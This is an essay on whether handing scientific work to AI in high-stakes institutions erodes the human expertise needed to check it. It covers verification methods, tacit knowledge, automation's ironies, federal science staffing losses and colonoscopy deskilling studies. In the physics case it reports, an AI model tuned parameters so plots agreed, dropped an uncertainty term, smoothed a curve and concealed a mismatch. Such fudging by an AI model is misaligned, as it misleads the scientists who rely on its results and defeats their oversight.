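# Loss of Scientific Expertise and the Ability to Check AI's Work in Critical Science

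## What does checking an AI's scientific work require?

Critical science is work whose errors could cause grave harm and are hard to discover in time, such as assessing nuclear weapons or regulating drugs. Institutions that do this work are giving AI systems tasks that scientists used to do, such as writing code, running simulations and analysing data. Some researchers fear that this will erode the skill people need to notice when the AI is wrong. Others reply that there is little evidence of skill loss, that expertise changes form instead of vanishing, or that experiments, proofs and other AI systems can be used to check the AI's work. The dispute is about verification, or checking, which means finding out whether an output is correct enough to act on.

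*Vibe physics*, an essay on the website of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of such checking from theoretical physics. In it, Schwartz, a Harvard professor, describes two weeks in December 2025 that he spent supervising the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in the distribution of that number, and the project was to correct the prediction there. After three days he had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the plots matched what he expected.

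When Schwartz then read the paper closely, he found that the model had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreement. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the error band looked too wide, and had then smoothed the curve. The worst mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. The model had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem, even though he had picked the calculation because he was confident he could do it himself. Newer models are much stronger, so the case is a poor guide to how often AI makes mistakes today. It is more useful as an example of how he found the errors.

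### Four ways to check

A person can, in principle, check an AI-written analysis by comparing it with ground truth, verifying it formally, redoing it independently, or judging from experience whether it is plausible.

Ground truth is an independent fact, such as a measurement or a test result, that someone can check an output against. The comparison is convincing because it does not depend on how the analyst reached the answer, but it requires a relevant measurement before the decision is made. Collider data can test the predictions in Schwartz's paper, but that comparison became a follow-up project. While writing, he had only a simulation code, a program that calculates how a physical system behaves, usually from equations and fitted data. Agreement between two calculations is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific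 Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for battery materials, where a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and chemists must still interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence. Sometimes the decisive test is ruled out. The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in 1992, and stockpile stewardship, the programme that keeps its weapons safe and reliable without such tests, relies partly on the judgment of weapons designers.

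Formal proof checking suits mathematics and some software. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that confirms every step of a formal proof, and it can accept a proof or return a detailed error within seconds. Somebody must first translate the claim into a formal language and check that the formal statement matches the intended question. No proof can establish that a drug is safe enough to prescribe, because that depends on what the drug does in people's bodies.

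Redoing the work takes a person or system able to do it, enough time, and enough independence that the second attempt does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Schwartz estimated that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so a full repeat would have cancelled the gain in speed. Instead, he had models from OpenAI and Google check the detailed calculations. The models caught one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms, and he found those himself. Models that learned from much the same literature may well miss the same errors. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four providers the same hypothesis-writing tasks in two natural sciences, and the answers converged in meaning. That result is only suggestive here, because writing hypotheses is a different task from checking algebra.

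Judging plausibility takes the least effort of any check, and someone with the right experience can do it even when the other checks are impossible. Schwartz thought one logarithmic term in the draft seemed off, and by asking about it he discovered that the model had been covering up a mismatch. But he missed that the central formula was wrong. Experienced scientists can also reject true findings. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of periodic crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues recount that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, until quasi-periodic crystals explained it. Shechtman received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation.

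How much a checker needs to know varies widely. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, observes that some checks take little effort and are limited in scope, while others require nearly the competence needed to do the work. Suppose an AI reports that the integral of x·eˣ is (x − 1)·eˣ. Finding that answer takes integration by parts, but checking it takes only differentiation. The derivative of (x − 1)·eˣ is eˣ + (x − 1)·eˣ, which is x·eˣ. It is much harder to check whether that was the right integral to compute for the physical problem at hand, and a student who has never set up such a problem may not know how to begin.

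In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) makes the stronger claim that verification requires the same expertise as production. On this view, a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand cannot tell whether an AI's coding captures the right themes. The argument is conceptual and untested, and the integral is a counterexample to its general form. It is more persuasive for work that has no bounded check. Schwartz's experience falls somewhere in between. The model did not identify the tests that would expose its mistakes, so he named the standard cross-checks of his field one by one. The model ran each in about five minutes, and each revealed bugs. He did not have to redo the calculation, but he did need to know which checks to ask for, which he had learned from a career spent on such calculations.

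### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Experienced checkers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People acquire it by practice and by working with those who have it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of it, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension* (Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

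Checking scientific work is more like recognising a face than riding a bicycle, the standard example of tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that any description of a friend's face would fit millions of other people, yet we recognise the friend at a glance. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they learn to diagnose it only by practising at the bedside under a teacher. He argues that we recognise a whole by relying on its details without attending to them, and that we lose sight of the whole if we attend to the details one by one. An expert may therefore see that a result is wrong without being able to say why, which makes the skill hard to teach from a manual and the judgement hard to defend in a meeting.

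The sociologist Harry Collins came upon tacit knowledge while studying how scientists in laboratories pass information to one another. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. He interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Much had been written about the laser, and several of the people he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that learned to build it did so through visits, telephone calls or staff moves that put them in contact with a laboratory that had already succeeded. Four of the twelve links he traced involved people who moved for a long period. Respondents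 twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

The builders did not always know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (opposition to a changing current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame and copied the frame. Experts could also pass on needless worries. One source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another group found impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

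Collins warned that he had chosen an unusually favourable case, a new field in which the skill was visible in the apparatus. Some scientists also withheld details from rivals, so written accounts fell short partly because of secrecy. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made explicit. The difference matters to any institution that hopes to preserve its know-how, because it can record knowledge that people have merely neglected to write down, if it asks in time.

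The laser study has another limitation as evidence about checking. Building the laser took tacit skill, but checking that it worked took hardly any, because the beam could make a laboratory wall smoke. Collins found the opposite situation among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He told Physics Today that they disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything at all. Repeating the experiment could not settle the matter, because they also disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition. Tacit skill therefore matters most for checking when ground truth is missing or disputed.

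Missing know-how can also delay an independent repeat, even when people agree on what to measure. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor (how slowly vibrations die away in the crystal) until 1999, 20 years after they were made. He attributes at least some of the delay to know-how that had not reached the Western scientists.

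AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, and Bisht and colleagues argue that they therefore lack the unwritten knowledge that scientists gain from practice. A chemist may know from experience that a certain conductivity reading reflects the shape of the sample more than the material, but may never have published this. If an AI misinterprets such a reading, a checker who has only read the same papers will probably make the same mistake. Recording what people know closes some of the gap. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on failed syntheses that had never been published, and the trials it selected did better than those that experienced chemists chose.

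### The ironies of automation

If people learn to judge by doing the work, automating the work may weaken their judgment. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in the control rooms of industrial process plants. Once an automatic controller runs the plant, the operators' remaining jobs are to check that it is working properly and to take over when it is not. Both jobs require skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people readily recall only what they use often. Operators must also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than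 usual.

Bainbridge added that the monitors of her day were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would have no chance to acquire. She also described a problem that practice cannot solve. If a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, it can hardly expect a human to judge whether the computer decided well. *Ironies of Automation* argues largely from earlier studies and experience of such plants. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three domains, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

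The parallel with science is loose. A plant operator may have minutes to respond, and nobody can attentively watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour. A scientist can spend weeks on an AI's analysis and ask colleagues for help. The points about fading skill and about successors apply better to science, because they depend on practice and have little to do with speed.

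Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which organisations have reason to do the reverse. When an automated checker already catches nearly every error, an extra hour of staff training prevents few more, so an organisation that weighs the cost of training against the errors it prevents will train its people less. In the paper's numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real organisation. The model does show that skill can decline without anyone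 being careless, because its managers foresee the loss and accept it.

### The argument as a chain

The case for worrying about AI in critical science joins these ideas together:

1. AI takes over work that scientists used to do.
2. Experts leave or practise less.
3. Beginners learn less.
4. Fewer people can recognise errors.
5. No other check fills the gap.
6. Harmful errors pass.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. AI may take over much of the work and leave experts with harder practice than before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding by the economists Autor and Thompson that automation raises the expertise a job demands when it removes the least expert tasks, and lowers it when it removes the most expert ones. Beginners may learn as much as ever. Osano notes that calculators did not cause the collapse in numeracy that teachers had feared, but doubts that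 this settles the matter. Students still had to work out by hand whatever a calculator could not do, whereas generative AI offers plausible output at every level and does not show where its competence ends. Experts may also become scarce without much harm, if an experiment or a proof checker catches the errors they would have caught.

Whether weaker reviewers let more errors through also depends on how many errors the AI makes and how many analyses the institution runs. Suppose that scientists make ten serious errors in a thousand analyses and reviewers miss a fifth of them, so two get through. If an AI makes only two errors per thousand and weakened reviewers miss half, one gets through, and the institution is safer even though its reviewers are worse. But if the AI's speed leads the institution to run ten thousand analyses, ten errors get through.

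No one has yet measured the central connection, whether a change in practice alters people's later ability to detect errors unaided. Gan and Gan surveyed evidence from medicine and aviation and found no study that isolates this effect.

An institution can lose expertise in at least three ways, which call for different remedies. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. It weakens the expert pipeline, the years of junior work, training and mentoring through which beginners become experts. Institutions also lose expertise when scientists whose skills are intact retire or resign, taking their tacit knowledge with them. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, observes that senior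 engineers often work faster and better with AI, while younger workers lose the benefit of collaborating with experts. An institution in that position could look more productive for years and discover its shortage of experts only when its senior people retire.

Reviewers whose skills are intact can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Practice might restore a faded skill, but it would do little for a reviewer who can spot the error and trusts the machine anyway. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found the bias in both experts and novices and found that training and instructions had not prevented it.

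## Are critical scientific institutions losing their experts?

US federal agencies lost scientists in 2025 much faster than in earlier decades. Clare Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, found from government personnel records that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell 12 percent between 2024 and 2025, after falling 8 percent between 1998 and 2024. The journal Science counted 10,109 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health fields who left federal jobs in 2025, or 14 percent of all such staff, according to Slashdot's *US Government Lost More Than 10,000 STEM PhDs Last Year*. Institutions in other countries may be faring differently.

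Why people left matters for the argument about AI. Scientists may retire, lose their jobs to budget cuts, take better offers elsewhere, or leave because AI now does their work. The big change in 2025, though, was the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. It froze most hiring, dismissed many probationary employees, and offered "deferred resignation", which let employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September go on paid leave until then.

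### What the federal figures count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the broadest count of federal staff losses in *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The 22 agencies it covers together had nearly 256,000 fewer employees in January 2026 than in December 2024, a fall of about 11 percent. Agencies that do, fund or regulate science lost larger shares of their staff.

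| Agency | December 2024 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 1,719 | 1,161 | −32.5% |
| Department of Energy | 17,607 | 12,431 | −29.4% |
| NASA | 17,999 | 14,267 | −20.7% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 93,035 | 74,795 | −19.6% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,903 | 2,477 | −14.7% |

These numbers include everyone from physicists to payroll clerks but leave out contractors, so they are a rough guide to lost expertise, especially as Zhang found that the science agencies' greatest losses were in administration and programme management. The Energy Department's figure is also in doubt. Using records published by February 2026, Zhang put its loss at 15 percent, about half of GAO's figure. GAO warns that its counts may not match the public database because the dates and methods differ. However, NASA's loss doubled in a later release of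 the records while the percentages for other science agencies barely changed, so late departures do not obviously explain the gap.

Across the 22 agencies, 83 percent of those who left retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who took deferred resignation. Formal layoffs made up only 2 percent of departures. Deferred resignation was open to people who were about to retire anyway, so nobody can say exactly how many retirements it caused and how many it brought forward. According to Zhang, it accounted for more than half of departures at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, but less than a fifth at the National Institutes of Health.

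Budget cuts explain only part of the staff losses. Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science agencies for fiscal 2026, Government Executive (2026) reported, although the administration canceled many research grants. Agencies that kept most of their money still lost staff and hired few replacements. At the agencies Zhang examined, new employees made up at most 2 percent of the workforce, while departures ranged from 7 to 30 percent. Newcomers also left, and at the Energy Department probationary employees did so at almost twice the rate of staff as a whole, according to GAO.

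### The overseers of nuclear cleanup

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management cleans up the contaminated buildings, soil and radioactive waste left by decades of nuclear weapons production. Contractors do most of the work, and the office's federal employees oversee and check it. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that 409 of these employees left in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Of the 409, 312 (76 percent) took deferred resignation, and 180 held jobs that the office classes as mission-critical, such as engineering and physical science. Fourteen nuclear engineers left and 19 remained.

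The office was short of staff well before this. GAO found 263 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2023, when 44 percent of staff were due to become eligible for retirement by 2030. Two years later the share was 35 percent of the remaining staff, as would be expected if older employees were more likely than younger ones to take the offer. Retirement and government policy probably both contributed to the loss of staff.

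The vacancy rate rose from 17 percent in GAO's 2024 report to 45 percent at the end of fiscal 2025. The rate depends on how many people the office says it needs, so a rise or fall may partly reflect a change in that estimate. The 45 percent figure is based on an estimate from fiscal 2023, which officials were reassessing in March 2026. A lower estimate would reduce the number of vacancies even if the office hired no one. The office planned to recruit about 174 people during fiscal 2026, well under half the number who had left the year before.

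Some sites lost a large part of their federal oversight. At Hanford in Washington state, the number of federal employees fell from 305 to 209 in a year, The Spokesman-Review reported. At Carlsbad, New Mexico, which has the country's only deep underground repository for certain nuclear wastes, all four facility oversight jobs were vacant, according to the news outlet NOTUS. The Energy Department told NOTUS that the cleanup office still had the expertise to carry out its critical projects. In 2024, GAO concluded that understaffing and poor workforce management had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents. Those accidents happened before the 2025 departures, and GAO's newer report counts staff but does not measure whether safety has worsened since.

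### Nuclear weapons: the agency and its laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, has a small federal staff. About 59,000 contractor employees run its eight sites, including the three laboratories that design weapons and assess their condition. The employees dismissed in February 2025 were federal staff, so the dismissals did not directly remove any weapons designers from the laboratories.

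Accounts of those dismissals differ. The agency initially laid off more than 300 people, according to E&E News' *DOE fires and then rehires nuclear staff*. NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that it had issued 177 termination notices and withdrawn 150 of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025) reported that the agency could not reach everyone it had reinstated and that some were reconsidering whether to return. A few days later, NNSA wrote in its letter that all 150 were back at work. The 27 people it did not take back were mostly analysts and administrative staff, and two were general engineers.

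The agency probably lost more experience through deferred resignation. By 20 February 2025, 153 NNSA employees had asked to take it. *Top nuke officials admit staffing challenges after DOGE layoffs, hiring freeze* (2025), a reposted newspaper story, later put the loss at more than 130 out of about 2,000. The agency obtained exemptions for some groups it considered too hard to replace, including 122 nuclear engineers and programme managers who work on naval reactors. It told Markey that it could not refuse an individual's request unless that person's whole job category was exempt. Under that rule, an agency may lose the only person who knows a particular system because it cannot exempt that person alone.

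GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that NNSA was also competing with other agencies and private companies for people with the same skills. It had about 1,800 federal employees, and its planned budget requests fell some 200 positions short of what its own 2020 study had called for. When the government shut down in October 2025, NNSA furloughed 1,400 employees and kept 400 at work, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025). That was roughly the same total as in 2024, when the workforce was already too small by the agency's own estimate. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), Williams, the agency's head, told senators that private-sector competition for talent was intense and that 16.6 percent of the federal staff would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal 2026.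 He asked for enough money to employ 1,992 people, and Exchange Monitor reported that the agency planned to hire about 100.

None of this shows whether the laboratories have enough scientists. NNSA began to work that out but stopped. After a 2022 internal review called for a long-term plan for its scientific facilities and workforce, the agency asked its sites what they would need over the 20 years from 2025, beyond what existing budget plans covered. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) reports that the sites put their workforce needs alone at $1.2 billion a year, more than NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities combined.

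NNSA officials considered the data unreliable, with some reason. The agency had asked separately about workforce and "programmatic" needs, such as equipment and materials for experiments, but representatives of the Sandia and Livermore laboratories told GAO that programmatic spending could include staff. The laboratories may have answered the same question in different ways. NNSA left the workforce figures out of its 2024 plan rather than resolve the confusion. The plan had to supply information on facilities for another document by a deadline. It listed 46 investments in facilities, but NNSA had no plans to return to the question of who would work in them. After GAO objected, the agency promised to complete the workforce analysis by 31 December 2027, according to GAO's page on the report.

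The $1.2 billion is a poor measure of a shortage because it is a total of wish-list items that nobody reviewed. But NNSA has no better figure to show that its laboratories are adequately staffed. Demand for experts has also grown. The agency told Markey that it had gone from one weapons modernisation programme to seven, so the laboratories could run short of experts even if none left.

### The Food and Drug Administration and Elsa

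The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may be sold in the United States, brought in AI as it was losing staff. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), its parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May. In June the agency launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text). Staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review clinical trial plans, write code and pick out sites to inspect. At first they had to upload each document by hand.

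The FDA released a new version, Elsa 4.0, in May 2026. By then the agency had merged more than 40 separate data systems into one platform, HALO, and it began connecting Elsa to HALO so that reviewers could query the agency's records directly. Someone assessing a new implant, for instance, might search earlier submissions, trial results and malfunction reports together. The new version can also analyse data, draw charts, generate documents and run custom agents, which carry out a series of steps for the user. Athni points out that, with these systems connected, an error in retrieving or summarising evidence can now spread through a review instead of staying in one answer.

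*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some early users found Elsa accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers. In July 2025 three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said that anything a reviewer had no time to double-check was unreliable. Another, quoted by Futurism from the same CNN report, complained of wasting a lot of extra time because they had to be so vigilant. These reviewers noticed errors, so they evidently still had the skill to catch Elsa's mistakes, but they were short of time, and losing colleagues would make that worse. However, the accounts come from a handful of people and give no error rate. The FDA has since moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude models to Google's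 Gemini, so complaints from 2025 are weak evidence about the current version.

The agency's replies shifted over a few weeks. In June 2025, FDA officials told an industry meeting that they had taken critical steps to prevent Elsa from hallucinating, or making things up (RAPS, *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate*, 2025). The following month the commissioner, Marty Makary, told CNN that he had not heard the specific complaints and that using Elsa was voluntary. He conceded that it could "potentially hallucinate", like other language models, and an FDA spokesman accused CNN of mischaracterising the agency's information (Gizmodo, *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'* contrasts Makary's earlier prediction that Elsa would transform drug approval with his later statement that most staff were using it for organisational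 tasks such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

Use of AI then seems to have spread quickly. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., testified that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI to speed up drug approvals, according to the law firm Sidley's article *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. The figure does not measure how much of a review AI does, and it may include reviewers who use AI only for minor tasks such as tidying up an email. When it announced Elsa 4.0, the FDA said that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output.

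The FDA can keep that promise only if it has people with enough time to do so. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Athni warns that sudden staff cuts could leave the FDA unable to check Elsa's output rigorously, and that reviewers who read less of the primary evidence may gradually lose their judgment. The warning is reasonable, but Athni does not measure either effect. It is also unclear how far the FDA will take its AI plans. Makary resigned in May 2026, and by early December HHS had named Sara Brenner as the agency's third head of the year, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*.

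### Did AI replace the people who left?

No agency in these cases has announced that AI will do the work of its departed scientists. When asked why it had cut staff, NNSA cited the administration's commitment to a smaller government. Williams told senators that AI could speed up discovery and the design of materials and weapons, and in the same testimony asked for money to employ more people. The FDA says Elsa removes tedious work so that its scientists can concentrate on science. GAO's report on the cleanup office attributes most of the departures to deferred resignation and does not mention AI.

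An agency could still be replacing people with AI without saying so, by leaving posts empty because AI helps the remaining staff do the work. The available counts would not show this, because they sort departures only by agency, occupation or type of separation. Better evidence would be a hiring plan that cites AI as a reason to recruit fewer people, or a comparison between similar offices that adopted AI at different times.

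The FDA's mass dismissals in April 2025 and its new AI assistant in June had a common source. The same administration wanted fewer employees and, as Athni notes, directed agencies to adopt generative AI in the name of efficiency. This is enough to explain the close timing without supposing that either event caused the other. The case that AI replaced staff is weaker still for the cleanup office and NNSA, because known causes account for the losses well: the government paid people to leave, the workforce was ageing and NNSA faced competition for skilled staff.

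Staff shortages may yet lead agencies to rely more heavily on AI. This is most likely to happen at the FDA. If the agency fills its vacancies, many of the new reviewers will learn the job with its AI tool, Elsa, already available.

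## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI assists them?

Experts who stay in their jobs may still lose skill if AI takes over part of their work. In a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried that relying too much on AI would make them lose skills, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* These worries are not evidence of skill loss, and few researchers have tested how professionals perform without AI after getting used to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, of doctors who perform colonoscopies in Poland.

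### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors performed without AI after they had become used to it.

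Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. It switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to learn the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

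The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more bowel cancer. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

| Unassisted colonoscopies | Before AI (795) | After AI (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
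| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. Commenting in the same journal, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, as Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reported.

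### Why the fall may not be skill loss

A before-and-after comparison can show that a rate fell, but anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. The adenoma detection rate is especially hard to interpret because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The rate drops if doctors overlook more adenomas or if fewer patients have any.

The patients changed between the two periods of the study. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the centres adopted AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. They adjusted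 for patients' sex and whether they were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the centres adopted AI. But the reason for the examination, which also affects what a doctor is likely to find, was unknown for 37 percent of patients. Data from similar centres that had not adopted AI would have shown whether detection fell there too.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the colonoscopies they did with AI, compared with 22.4 percent of those they did without it in the same months and 28.4 percent before the AI arrived. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have lowered doctors' unaided performance, in which case trials that compare assisted with unassisted colonoscopy exaggerate the benefit of the tool. A change in patients would explain the numbers just as well, because it would lower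 both of the later rates.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, pointed to the patient differences and noted that the study did not report withdrawal times, which would have shown whether the doctors were rushing. Doctors inspect the bowel mostly while withdrawing the camera, so they find less if they withdraw it faster. Zhou also noted that the detection rate was low throughout, averaging 25.7 percent against a US target of 35 percent, so the result may not carry over to American doctors.

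The centres with the best results before AI declined the most. One fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7 percent. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* took this as a sign that top performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be regression to the mean. A centre that does unusually well for three months has probably had some luck, and will tend to do worse in the next three with or without AI.

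*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection, that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill. This objection is only partly persuasive. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure, but it varies so much between patients that chance could explain the change. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, did not fall at all, but there were only about 90 in the whole comparison, and large growths are easier to see. If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mainly small growths, and it is unclear how much that would harm patients.

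Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors were still practising without AI, performing 648 unassisted colonoscopies in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. A lapse of attention would still matter to patients, but doctors could presumably correct it faster than relearn a forgotten skill.

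In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors had reallocated their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this is safe as long as institutions preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The idea is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In a reply printed with the letters, three of the study's authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not address the missing withdrawal times or the change in patients.

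### Later studies found no lasting decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

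| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors, who had each performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, did better while they had AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps at the end than at the beginning and three found more.

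This is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less than it seems to. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. And AI did not help the experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and used it half-heartedly. If so, they were unlikely to become dependent on it. Experts elsewhere seem to benefit more from such tools. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection at every level of skill in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals.

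The two studies also tested doctors at different times. In Poland, the doctors were still alternating between days with AI and days without it. In Norway, the researchers tested them after they no longer had AI, and the experienced doctors did their final examinations about four months, on average, after the ones with AI. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the tool, which would make both results correct. But they did not test unaided performance during the AI phase, so their data cannot show whether performance dipped and then recovered.

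*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors while they were still using AI, following one Japanese hospital for three years after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, while those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

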